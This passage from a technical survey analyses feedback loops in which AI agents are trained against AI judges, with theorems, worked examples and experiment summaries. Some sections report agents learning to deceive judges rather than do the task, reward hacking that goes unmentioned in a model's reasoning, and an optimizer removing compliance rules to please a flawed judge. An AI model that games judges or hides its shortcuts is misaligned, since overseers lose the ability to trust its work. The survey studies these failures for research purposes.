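| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.429 | 0.327 |

The alternating models have a loss of 1 in every round. Half of their data are 0 and half are 1, so always predicting ½ would have had a loss of ¼, and the regret stays at ¾ per round. The models fitted to all past data stay at or just below ½, and their average loss approaches ¼. For this algorithm and loss, the general bound on regret per round is (1 + log T)/T, or about 0.056 after 100 rounds and 0.008 after 1,000. The mixture also approaches the performative optimum here, though Farina and Perdomo note that this isn't true in general.

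Mixtures in this example can come arbitrarily close to stability, but none is exactly stable. Every model has a loss of at least ¼ on its own data, and every model below ½ has a loss greater than ¼, while some constant prediction always has a loss of ¼ or less on the combined data.

### When the last model never settles

The theorem applies to the average over all rounds, so the current model can keep changing. With the steps of one tenth discussed earlier, the threshold loop alternates between about 0.47 and 0.53. An even mixture of those two models has a loss of 0.277, while the best constant has a loss of 0.25 on the same data. The mixture is therefore within 0.03 of stability, even though retraining always changes the model.

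The movement can be much larger. Let the model be a point θ = (u, v) on a disc of radius 1, let all the data sit at z = (−v, u), a quarter turn away, and let the loss be the inner product θ·z. The model's loss on its own data is then always zero. Gradient descent that starts anywhere except the centre spirals out to the edge and circles there. With the step sizes in Farina and Perdomo's theorem, proportional to 1/√t, it circles ever more slowly but never stops. Over a full circle the data average to (0, 0), so every fixed model also has an average loss of zero, and none does better than the models in use. The mixture approaches stability, but the latest model keeps circling and never reaches the one stable model, at the centre.

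A developer who wants the theorem's guarantee must therefore keep the old models and draw among them. For judges, this most naturally means drawing one saved judge for each training run of an agent, since D(θ) describes agents optimised for a single judge. If a different judge scored every answer, the agent would adapt to the judges' average, and its outputs might not resemble those of an agent trained against any one of them. This is an inference from the definitions, and the theorem does not cover such an agent.

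The same proof covers several learners who shift each other's data, like the forecasters in Piliouras and Yu's model. An earlier guarantee by Adhyyan Narang and colleagues required the squares of all the learners' feedback strengths to add up to less than 1, so it covered eleven learners at 0.3 each but not twelve. Farina and Perdomo's proof requires only that each learner use a no-regret algorithm. But the mixture it produces is over whole rounds, so companies using it for their judges would all have to draw the same past round, which takes coordination that competitors may not have.

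### Fewer deployments, and a single model again

If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, gradient descent can need on the order of 1/κ² deployments to bring a mixture within κ of stability, which is a million for κ = 0.001. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce this to roughly d·log(1/κ), where d is the number of parameters. Their method deploys a model near the middle of the remaining range, uses the average gradient on the resulting data to rule out part of that range, and repeats. It then computes the mixture's weights from the recorded gradients, without further deployments.

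For a rubric with ten adjustable weights and κ = 0.001, d·log(1/κ) is about 70, ignoring constants and smaller factors, which is a real saving. There is also a proof that no method can do much better in the worst case when κ is at most 1/d. For a reward model with billions of parameters, d·log(1/κ) is far larger than a million, and gradient descent is the better choice because its bound doesn't depend on d.

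Both papers assume a convex loss, and without one even approximate stability can be impossible. For example, if θ lies between 0 and 1, the data are always z = θ, and the loss is 1 − (z − θ)², then every model has the worst possible loss on its own data. For any mixture of models, at least one of the constant predictions 0 and 1 has a loss at least ¼ lower than the mixture's.

When ρ is at most 1, developers don't have to keep randomising. The mixtures from the second paper satisfy a slightly stronger condition than stability, and Farina and Perdomo use this to prove that the average of a mixture's parameters is a single model that is stable to the same accuracy. Their result includes ρ = 1, where the contraction theorem gives no guarantee. Deploying the average produces different data from deploying the mixture, and the proof needs the loss to be curved enough to outweigh that difference.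 In the threshold example, the difference isn't bounded in this way. The average of the mixture is close to ½, and a developer who deployed it alone and retrained would go back to alternating between 0 and 1.

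## Drift toward the preferences of a fixed judge

A loop with a fixed, consistent judge often settles without any of these methods. If each version of the agent is trained from the previous one, though, even a slight preference in the judge can eventually determine almost every answer.

### How a small preference compounds

Suppose a judge gives answer i the score sᵢ, and developers look for the policy π that maximises

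Σ πᵢ·sᵢ − T·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is the IPO objective from earlier with scores in place of win rates. The temperature T replaces 1/β, so a higher T means a stronger penalty for departing from the reference policy. The same calculation gives

new πᵢ ∝ π_ref,i · exp(sᵢ/T)

If the judge scores answer A 0.1 higher than answer B, an update at T = 1 multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(0.1), or about 1.105. If the two answers were equally likely before the update, A's share rises to 52.5%.

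If the reference never changes, repeating the update gives the same policy again, and A stays at 52.5%. If developers replace the reference with the latest policy every round, the factors multiply, and after t rounds the odds are exp(0.1t):

| Rounds | Odds of A over B, refreshed reference | A's share, refreshed reference | A's share, fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 52.5% |
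| 10 | 2.7 | 73% | 52.5% |
| 20 | 7.4 | 88% | 52.5% |
| 50 | 148 | 99.3% | 52.5% |

An answer that starts out rare can take over in the same way. If A's share starts at 1%, it reaches 60% after 50 rounds.

Refreshing the reference for t rounds has exactly the same effect as one update from the original reference at temperature T/t. Fifty rounds at T = 1 therefore equal a single update with a penalty fifty times weaker. Developers can easily miss this if they only monitor the change per round. When A and B start out equal, the KL divergence between successive policies never exceeds about 0.001, and these divergences add up to about 0.025 over all fifty rounds, but the final policy's divergence from the original policy is 0.65.

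With Chen and colleagues' partly refreshed reference at α = 0.9, the odds settle in between, at 2.7 to 1.

These figures are based on the assumptions that training finds the exact optimum each round and that the model can represent any distribution over answers. Neither is true in practice, so the calculation predicts the direction of drift more reliably than the number of rounds it takes.

### Curation has the same effect

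The idea that repeated selection compounds like this comes from *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024). The paper was motivated by image generators. A service such as Midjourney shows a user four images, the user picks one to enlarge, and the enlarged images later end up in training data. The next model then shifts toward what users like, even though nobody fits a reward model or computes a penalty.

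In the fixed-judge model, users choose among K candidates by the exponential rule described earlier for Wei and colleagues, who extend this model to preferences that change with the generator. When K is very large, each round of retraining on the chosen outputs multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward. After t rounds, the generator is the same as one trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback with a KL penalty of weight 1/t.

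The drift is slower with fewer candidates. When the reward gap is small, each round with K candidates adds about (K − 1)/K of the gap to the logarithm of the odds. If users choose between two images, it takes about 100 rounds to reach the 148-to-1 odds in the table. If they choose among four, the odds are about 42 to 1 after 50 rounds.

Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the loop converges to the original model restricted to the highest-reward outputs, provided the original model gives those outputs some positive probability. The probability of every other output goes to zero, even if its reward is only slightly lower. This is because the average of exp(r) rises each round by at least (K − 1)/K times the variance of exp(r), divided by the maximum of exp(r), so it can stop rising only when all the outputs have the same reward.

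Mixing in data from a fixed reference source prevents this collapse. In the example with answers A and B, if there are many candidates and half of each round's data comes from the original, evenly split model, A's share settles at 52.5%. With only 10% original data, it settles at about 69%. Ferbach and colleagues prove a general limit on how far the model can move from the reference, but the limit requires a lot of reference data. With four candidates, the mix must contain more than three parts reference data to one part curated data.

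This was tested on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. In each round, an image generator produced 50,000 images, simulated users kept 2,500 of them, and the generator was retrained on those. When the reward was a classifier's estimated probability that the image showed a plane, the generator collapsed to producing planes within ten rounds.

A second reward better shows how an unintended preference can build up. This reward was the classifier's confidence in its top prediction, and was not designed to favour any class. But the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes grew steadily more uneven. When the developers used two parts real images to one part curated ones, the mix stayed roughly even, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

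### Which errors matter

A judge's scores can be inaccurate without doing any harm. In Wahi's example, a judge adds the same constant to every score. It still ranks answers correctly, and the constant cancels out of the update above. More generally, if a judge's scores always rise with true quality, each update increases average quality, though perhaps faster or slower than accurate scores would.

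Optimising for a judge often improves human ratings. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on human demonstrations and then against a reward model. People preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

Harm comes from errors that change the ranking, and it may not appear at first. In an example of Wahi's, there are five possible answers. The best has a true reward of 0.9, and the judge gives it 0.8. Two rarer answers, with starting probabilities of 3.5% and 0.5%, have true rewards of only 0.4 and 0.1, but the judge gives them 0.92 and 1. Wahi varies the strength of a single optimisation step, which is equivalent to running more rounds with a refreshed reference at T = 1:

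| Rounds | Average score from the judge | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.14 |

For the first few rounds, the agent mostly moves away from answers that are bad by any standard, which the judge is right about. True reward peaks at about 0.67 after six rounds. Later, the agent mainly chooses between the best answer and the two overrated ones, and the judge is wrong about these. A fixed reference would keep the agent where it is after one round, which avoids the later decline in true reward but gives up most of the gain.

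The decline can also start immediately. In another version of the example, the judge overrates the most common answer, which is worthless. The first round then lowers the true reward from 0.31 to 0.28.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an error of this kind in a production system that reviewed contracts. A data-processing bug had marked some contracts with missing tax clauses as compliant, so the judge counted the agent's correct warnings as mistakes. The automatic optimizer responded by deleting the tax rules from the agent's prompt. The prompt change described earlier, which raised a judge's pass rate without improving precision, came from the same set of systems. In that case, the optimizer found vocabulary that the judge scored highly without anyone pointing it out.

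Pressure on the wrong signal can also hide shortcuts instead of removing them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. In that run, hacking-related terms became 61% rarer, but signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

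### The judge's knowledge center

Many training pipelines use a judge only to accept or reject each output, and developers then retrain the agent on the accepted ones. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves where such a loop ends when the model is a linear regression.

The true relationship is y = x·θ* plus noise. The judge, or verifier, accepts a data point if y is close enough to x·θ_c, where θ_c is the judge's "knowledge center", in effect its estimate of θ*. The judge outputs only yes or no, not θ_c itself. Each round, the current model generates data, the judge filters them, and developers refit the model on what remains.

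A one-dimensional version of the loop shows why the model moves toward the center of the judge's accepted range. Suppose the model's outputs are normally distributed around θ with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge accepts outputs between −1 and 1, a range centered on 0. If θ starts at 1, the judge rejects every output above 1 and accepts most of those below it. The average accepted output is 0.28, which becomes the new θ. With unlimited samples, the next two values of θ are 0.08 and 0.02.

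A more lenient judge that accepts anything between −3 and 3 moves θ only from 1 to 0.945 in the first round, but toward the same center. Yi and colleagues' theorem has the same feature, since strictness affects how fast the model converges but not where it converges to. For some number q below 1,

E‖θₖ − θ_c‖² ≤ q²ᵏ · E‖θ₀ − θ_c‖² + sampling error

where k counts the rounds. The sampling error tends to zero if the number of accepted samples per round grows without limit. This is another contraction, and the judge is what makes it one. If developers refitted the model on its own unfiltered outputs, the parameters would stay where they were on average, and random errors would build up.

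Yi and colleagues distinguish three regimes according to the judge's bias, which is the distance between θ_c and θ*:

- With no bias, the model keeps improving and converges to the truth.
- With a small bias, it improves at first, then levels off or gets worse.
- With a large bias, it ends up worse than it started.

The single-number example can show the last two. Suppose the true value is 0.2, so the strict judge's bias is 0.2. A model that starts at 1 has an error of 0.8. Its error falls to 0.08 after one round, then rises to 0.12 and 0.18 over the next two as the model moves past the true value toward the judge's center. A model that starts at 0.3 has an error of 0.1 and ends with an error of 0.2.

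The same judge therefore makes the weaker model more accurate and the stronger one less accurate. In the limit, the model's error equals the judge's bias, so the loop improves the model in the long run only if the judge is closer to the truth than the original model was. A judge that was accurate enough to improve an early agent may not be accurate enough to improve a later one.

The paper's simulations of linear regression matched its theorem. With a biased judge and a sample that grew from 100 to 5,500 over 60 rounds, the model converged to the judge's center instead of the truth, and it converged faster when the judge was stricter.

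They also trained a generator of handwritten digits on only 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own outputs. A separately trained classifier acted as the judge, keeping the 10% that looked most realistic for each digit. Image quality improved quickly and then levelled off. The best result had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 21.17 (lower is better), compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. When the judge was trained on less real data, quality levelled off earlier or declined, and retraining without a judge badly degraded the images.

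Their language-model experiment provides less evidence about bias. In each round, SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, wrote news summaries, and a filter kept the 12.5% with the highest word overlap with reference summaries. Overlap on new articles rose for several rounds and then levelled off, while without filtering it showed no lasting gain. But the filter and the test used the same overlap measure, so the experiment couldn't have detected a model that scored better while writing worse summaries.

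### Training against reasoning judges

In practice, nobody knows a judge's bias exactly. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore treat one strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, from 0 to 9, on about 164,000 training examples. They then trained agents against the smaller judges and used gpt-oss-120b to score the results.

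The smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some gave a score directly, while others reasoned in writing first. The agents were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, each trained for up to 1,200 steps.

With judges that didn't reason, most agents eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained against, while their gold-standard scores rose for a time and then fell. The two sets of scores diverged with all three agents and every size of judge, though larger judges generally delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent the divergence.

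Agents trained against the main reasoning judges kept improving by the gold standard as well. This difference would have been hard to predict from how well each judge agreed with the gold standard on ordinary outputs. The table gives that agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 means perfect agreement:

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold standard | Agents' scores from the gold standard |
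|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | fell after a peak |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold standard's rubrics | 89.7 | stayed low or fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold standard | 85.9 | rose to a high level |
| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement alone | 85.1 | stayed low or fell |

The 4B judge trained on the gold standard's written reasoning agreed with the gold standard slightly less than the plain 14B judge did, but agents trained with the 4B judge got far higher gold-standard scores. Agreement is averaged over ordinary outputs, so an error too rare to affect the average can still dominate once an agent learns to produce the outputs that trigger it.

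Liu and colleagues inspected over 100 outputs from a Llama agent trained against the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had earned its high scores by learning to write outputs that deceive judges instead of doing the task. Its scores had risen slowly for most of the run and then rose sharply after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps. Changing the gold-standard judge's prompt to guard against the deception did not work.

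The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had no part in the training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the agent's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6% of the time. The agent has only 8 billion parameters, but it scored just below OpenAI's o3, which reached 92.4%. On the section of hard prompts, the agent scored only 39.1%, while a similar agent trained against a judge that compared answers in pairs scored 86.2%. The two Qwen agents did worse on the benchmark.

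One explanation is that the reasoning judges learned the gold standard's mistakes along with its reasoning, so drift toward their preferences included drift toward those mistakes. The experiment doesn't test this directly, but it does show that a rising score from a second judge is weak evidence of better work if both judges can be fooled in the same way.

### A judge without the information it needs

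A judge can also mislead an agent just by lacking information. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested this in a repair loop. A model answered a task, a judge reported what was wrong with the answer, and the model revised it. An automatic check then measured whether the answer had improved. Neither model's parameters changed, so the loop changed only the answers.

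They used three collections of tasks. IFEval contains instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit. HaluEval QA has questions with supporting source material, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems. An "informed" judge saw the relevant instruction, source or problem. A "blind" judge saw the answer without it, although on HaluEval it did see the question. The table gives the share of requirements met or answers correct:

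| After one round | IFEval | HaluEval QA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Exact result from the automatic check | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The blind judge made the system worse on IFEval and HaluEval, while the loss on GSM8K could be due to chance. Revision itself can do damage, so the comparison with a model told only to revise also matters. On IFEval, the blind judge's reports did clearly more harm than the bare request to revise. On HaluEval the two were too close to distinguish, and on GSM8K the bare request did much more harm.

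The loss on IFEval came from revisions that broke requirements the answer had already met. With the blind judge's reports, the model fixed 90 requirements and broke 331, compared with 98 fixed and 56 broken when it was told only to revise. The reports caused the model to break about six times as many requirements and didn't lead to more repairs. In 185 of the 331 cases, the judge had complained about the requirement even though the answer already met it. The other 146 were side effects of changes aimed at something else.

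Kumar and colleagues ran the loop for three rounds on 300 of the IFEval responses. With the blind judge, the share of requirements met fell from 85.1% to 73.1%, then to 70.6% and 68.3%. The share fell in every round, but most of the drop came in the first, unlike the steady multiplication of odds above. With the informed judge, the gains were 4.8, 2.5 and 0.2 percentage points, which suggests that the loop was close to settling.

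Showing the judge only the answer is an extreme case on IFEval. In a more realistic test, the judge also saw the user's request, but with the requirements removed, as if developers had put them in a separate system prompt. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points. The harm also appeared when Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. When given the necessary information, Claude improved results on all three collections, by 5.7 to 15.7 points, while the gains from an informed Gemini were small or absent outside IFEval.

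Smaller steps reduced the damage but did not reverse it. When the model acted only on the blind judge's most serious complaint, the first-round loss on the 300 responses fell from 10.1 points to 3.8. Giving the judge the missing information worked better. In a separate run, the model lost 12.0 points when the judge saw no requirements, gained 4.2 when it saw 63% of them, and gained 4.8 when it saw them all.

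## What happens when the judge adapts too

A fixed judge's preference stays the same strength as the agent drifts toward it, but a judge that learns from the agent's outputs can come to prefer whatever the agent already produces, so its preference grows. Wei and colleagues study this case in the loop described at the start, where users choose among a model's outputs, developers retrain the model on those choices, and the users' tastes then move toward the new outputs.

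### One equilibrium for every answer

Let λ be the share of training data that comes from the model's own chosen outputs, and let p_ref be the distribution of reference data from outside the loop. One round of retraining then gives

pₜ₊₁(x) = (1 − λ)·p_ref(x) + λ·pₜ(x)·Hₜ(x)

The users' choices multiply the share of output x by Hₜ(x). When users choose among many candidates, Hₜ(x) is exp(τ·r(x)) divided by the average of exp(τ·r) over the model's outputs. As before, r(x) is how well x matches the users' tastes, τ is how strongly they favor better matches, and κ is how fast their tastes move toward the average features of the outputs.

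Suppose there is no reference data, so λ = 1, and the model only writes answer A. Users have nothing else to choose, so retraining doesn't change the model. Their tastes shift to match the features of A and then stay there. The same is true of every other answer, however poor, so a loop with a thousand possible answers has at least a thousand equilibria.

An example with two answers shows how the loop picks one. Give A the features (1, 0) and B the features (0, 1), and let g be the users' preference for A over B. Each round multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(τg). Then g moves a fraction κ of the way toward A's lead, meaning A's share minus B's. The table starts from equal shares and g = 0.1, with τ = 1 and κ = 0.1, and compares this judge with one whose preference stays at 0.1:

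| Round | A's share, adapting judge | Preference for A | A's share, fixed judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.10 | 50% |
| 5 | 62% | 0.12 | 62% |
| 10 | 79% | 0.26 | 73% |
| 15 | 96% | 0.48 | 82% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 0.69 | 88% |

The two loops look the same for five rounds. A difference appears only once A has a clear lead, because that lead strengthens the judge's preference.

An early lead can even reverse the judge's preference. If A starts with 70% of the outputs while the users prefer B by 0.1, A's share falls to 66% over three rounds. But in that time the outputs, still mostly A, reverse the users' preference. A's share then recovers and passes 99% in round 18. With a fixed judge, B would take the majority in round 9 and keep it.

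Wei and colleagues prove this kind of lock-in only for answers that are already far ahead. When all answers have features at right angles, as here, the theorem applies only if the leading answer has more than 87.5% of the outputs and the users' tastes are within 0.25 of its features. From there, the share of all other answers shrinks geometrically. The theorem doesn't cover the takeovers from 50% and 70% above, which were calculated for one small example.

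The proof also requires that no other answer has the same features as the leader. If another answer does, users cannot distinguish the two, and every mixture of them is an equilibrium. For example, one agent might verify a total while another only writes "I verified the total". If their answers had the same features, the loop would not favour the honest agent.

### How much reference data is enough

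With enough reference data, the loop has one equilibrium and converges to it from any starting point. The proof is another contraction argument, with the distance between two models measured by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outputs. One round of choosing multiplies this distance by at most L_p, and the reference data then scale it by λ. With frozen tastes, the loop therefore converges if λL_p < 1. When tastes adapt, the condition becomes λ(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, where L_w limits how much a change in tastes can move the model.

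The stated constants are

L_p = 2e^(2τ)·(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ)

For τ = 1, they are about 139 and 109. The model's own outputs can then make up at most 0.7% of the data if tastes are frozen, and 0.3% if they adapt. The paper's proof actually supports constants half as large, because total variation includes a factor of ½ that the stated lemma leaves out. This barely helps, as the table shows:

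| Reference data needed at τ = 1 | Frozen tastes | Adapting tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Constants as stated | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Constants that the proof supports | 98.6% | 99.4% |
| Two-answer example, evenly split reference | any amount above zero | more than 33% |

The last row can be worked out by hand. Near an even split, a round of choosing adds τg/2 to A's lead, and the reference data then multiply the new lead by λ. Once the users' tastes have caught up, g equals the lead, so each round multiplies the lead by λ(1 + τ/2). The lead shrinks to zero if λ is below 1/(1 + τ/2), which is two thirds for τ = 1. (In this example, the outputs then approach an even split from any starting point, not just nearby ones.) With 20% reference data, there are two attracting equilibria, and whichever answer gets ahead ends with 81% of the outputs.

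So in this example, making a third of the data reference data is enough to give the loop a single equilibrium, while the theorem guarantees one only when nearly all of it is. The example also shows more clearly how adaptation raises the amount of reference data needed for a single equilibrium. A frozen judge needs only some, but an adapting one needs a substantial share. The minimum share doesn't depend on how fast the judge adapts.

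Wei and colleagues' experiments are far outside the range that the theorem covers. They used τ = 5, for which the condition allows fewer than one self-generated example in ten billion, but the model generated 10% to 100% of the data in their mixtures.

The main experiment retrained an image generator for 20 rounds on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with simulated users who began by wanting only airplanes or only cats. Without reference data, airplanes rose from about 10% of the images to over 95% when users began by wanting airplanes, and the generator shifted to cats when they began by wanting cats. A second type of image generator shifted toward airplanes more slowly, reaching 58% to 59% after ten rounds in three separate runs. GPT-2, a small language model, was retrained on news articles, and after ten rounds over 90% of its output was sports stories. The share of each news topic fluctuated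 from round to round instead of converging smoothly, which the researchers think reflects unstable fine-tuning on small datasets.

These runs are weaker evidence about adapting judges than about fixed ones, because the users' tastes moved only 1% of the way toward the outputs per round and still kept 82% of their initial direction after 20 rounds. In a separate test with faster adaptation (κ = 0.3), lock-in took longer. The generator's output was still varied in early rounds, so the users' tastes became less one-sided as they followed it. Their preference for airplanes regained its strength only as airplanes took over the output.

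The evidence for a single equilibrium is weaker. The run that began with airplane lovers and the run that began with cat lovers both stayed close to even shares when 90% of the training data were real images split evenly among the classes. But that mixture keeps every class between 9% and 19% of the training data, whatever the users choose, so both runs had to stay close to even whether or not they were approaching the same point.

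That arithmetic also guarantees, whether or not the loop converges, that each answer's share of the training data is at least (1 − λ)·p_ref(x) in every round. Wei and colleagues use this minimum to choose the reference data that protect rare classes at the lowest cost. To keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8% or more each, they took a third of the data from outside sources and gave each of the four classes about 24% of that third. After 20 rounds, each of the four made up between 8.4% and 11.3% of the images. An evenly mixed reference also met the target when it made up 80% of the data, but it cost about one and a half times as much.

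The guarantee assumes that the retrained model reproduces its training mix. GPT-2 did not reproduce it, even when trained only on evenly mixed real articles. The researchers raised their target to compensate, but still got 14.0% world news instead of the 15% they wanted.

### Refitting a reward model on fresh labels

The users in Wei and colleagues' work have no standard apart from their own tastes, so the loop cannot correct a mistake. Developers, however, refit reward models to new labels, which may carry information that the agent has not influenced.

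*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tests whether refitting helps in practice. Overoptimisation means that an agent's score from the reward model keeps rising while the quality of its answers levels off or falls. To measure this without paying human judges, the experimenters used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters instead. It labelled pairs of answers, and much smaller reward models, with 70 or 160 million parameters, learned to predict its labels. The agent had 410 million parameters.

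In each round, the current agent wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. The experimenters then fitted a new reward model, always starting from the same base, and trained an agent against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds, in most cases with eight random seeds.

In the first round, agents' average gold scores fell below zero once their KL divergence from the original model exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, agents trained from the original model still had positive scores at that distance, and the gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every design.

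The average scores also did not show the whole problem. In every round, the two models' full score distributions differed more as the agent moved far from the original. An agent under strong pressure can still find outputs that the latest reward model has not learned to score.

The choice of training data mattered most. Reward models trained on the labels from all rounds produced better agents than models trained on only the latest labels or on a sample of the same size drawn from all rounds. When the reward models were small, averaging them did not work as well as pooling the labels. With larger reward models, averaging their scores or using the lowest score worked almost as well by the fourth round.

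Pooling, which reuses data from earlier rounds, slows the judge's adaptation. In the fourth round, new labels are only a quarter of the total, so refitting is likely to change the model less than it did in the second. The plateau after three rounds may partly reflect this, so it doesn't by itself show that the judge had no errors left to correct.

The experimenters also compared ways to start each round's agent. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable. Continuing from the last agent was the worst, because an agent that had learned to exploit one reward model did not recover when given a better one. With this method, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Blending the weights of the last agent with those of its own starting point gave steady gains on average but didn't fix the runs that had gone most wrong.

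Restarting every agent from the same model also has a theoretical advantage, because each agent's outputs then depend only on the judge it trained against, apart from chance. The distribution map D(θ) requires this when the judge is treated as the model. An agent that continues from the last round is shaped by earlier judges as well. The drawback of restarting is that each agent must relearn everything in one training run, which limits how far it can improve.

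These results depended on a labeller the agents could not mislead. The gold model defined success and labelled every round, so the new labels were correct by definition. If people or language models did the labelling, a well-written bad answer could mislead them, and the refitted judge would learn their mistakes.

### Reweighting old labels

Fresh labels are expensive, and developers can instead try to get more out of the ones they have. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, refit the reward model on the original labels but give more weight to the pairs that the current agent is likelier to write. The weight of a pair of answers a and b is

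π_now(a)·π_now(b) / (π_old(a)·π_old(b))

where π_old is the agent that wrote the pair and π_now is the current one. If the current agent is twice as likely to write a and three times as likely to write b, the pair counts six times.

The correction is needed because a reward model can't fit human preferences perfectly everywhere. Fitting it to the old agent's answers makes it accurate on those answers but possibly less accurate on the new agent's, and even unlimited data of the same kind would not change that. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, the reweighted fit has the lowest achievable loss on the new agent's answers. Their error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, so the method needs more labels the further the new agent has moved from the old one.

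In practice, the researchers retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. On a task of summarising online posts, they used a larger reward model to compare a 1-billion-parameter agent's summaries with reference summaries. The agent's summaries scored higher 62.9% of the time after ordinary training and 73.6% of the time after training with two corrected refits of the reward model. When GPT-4.1 nano was used for both the labels and the final evaluation, the rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Gains on a chatbot task were about four percentage points.

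The reweighting may explain little of this. Extreme weights make a fit unreliable, so the researchers reduced the differences between weights by raising each one to the power 0.001. A pair that the current agent is a million times more likely to write then counts at most 1.4% more than before.

The method also changes the agent's penalty after each refit, so that it applies to departures from the latest agent instead of the original one. In a single-seed comparison, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5% with the same reward model. Adding one corrected refit raised it to 68.6%, and a second raised it to 71.7%. Most of the gain up to the first refit therefore came from updating the reference agent, which also lets a small preference compound under a fixed judge. Weakening the original penalty also helped, but less than the full method.

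Reweighting also can't add information that the labels lack. If the current agent has learned a trick that appears in none of the labelled pairs, no choice of weights will teach the reward model to reject it.

Refitting the judge after every 25,000 or 50,000 samples gave worse results than waiting for 100,000, perhaps because each update also resets the part of the training system that estimates future reward, which then needs time to become accurate again.

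### Rubrics that change with the agent

A judge with a written rubric faces a different problem as the agent improves. Many training methods compare several answers to the same prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If all the answers get the same score, the agent learns nothing from that prompt. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* measured how often this happened when training switched between agent and rubric on a fixed schedule, as in EvoLM:

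| Training step | Prompts where all answers scored the same | Rubrics in a valid format | Rubrics with redundant criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 32% | 70% | 28% |
| 400 | 27% | 87% | 16% |
| 600 | 27% | 99% | 23% |
| 800 | 29% | 95% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 82% | 23% |

The judge here keeps changing without steadily improving. The formatting of the rubrics improves and then worsens, and by the last checkpoint the agent learns nothing from almost half of the prompts. Over the last 500 steps, the agent's average score on five benchmarks rises only from 60.8 to 61.0.

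That paper's method, RACE, updates the rubric only when the rubric seems to be failing. A single 8-billion-parameter model alternates between answering prompts and writing rubrics, while a smaller frozen model applies the rubrics. If eight answers to a prompt get nearly the same score, RACE checks whether the answers are also nearly the same. If they are, it ignores the prompt. If they differ, it treats the rubric as having failed and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a pair. Rubric training begins when high, nearly equal scores have become common enough across recent prompts, and ends when the rubrics stop improving.

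Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, update the rubric generator at every training step instead. The agent writes several answers, the generator writes several rubrics, and a fixed judge model scores every answer against every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score. A rubric's reward has four equally weighted parts, which measure

- how widely it spreads the answers' scores
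- how varied its criteria are
- how closely it resembles a rubric prepared in advance
- how much the answers improve, by the prepared rubric, when the agent revises them to satisfy the new one.

The last two parts tie the rubrics to a standard that does not change as the agent changes. Their role is similar to that of the stable signal in Hardt's analysis, although no theorem covers this loop.

| | EvoLM | RACE | EvoRubrics |
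|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for a rubric update | every 50 steps | persistently high, nearly equal scores | every step |
| Anchor | frozen judge model | frozen judge model, and the old rubric's ranking of stored pairs | fixed judge model and prepared rubrics |
| Result with evolving rubrics | 71.3 | 73.0 | 20.8 |
| Result with static rubrics | 70.1 | 70.1 | 15.8 |
| Test | average of eight benchmarks | average of eight benchmarks | hard medical questions from HealthBench |

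The static rubrics in the first two columns came from the same 8-billion-parameter model that the other methods trained. The EvoRubrics results are for a 4-billion-parameter agent. With an 8-billion-parameter agent, EvoRubrics had a smaller advantage, scoring 23.0 against 20.5 for prepared rubrics.

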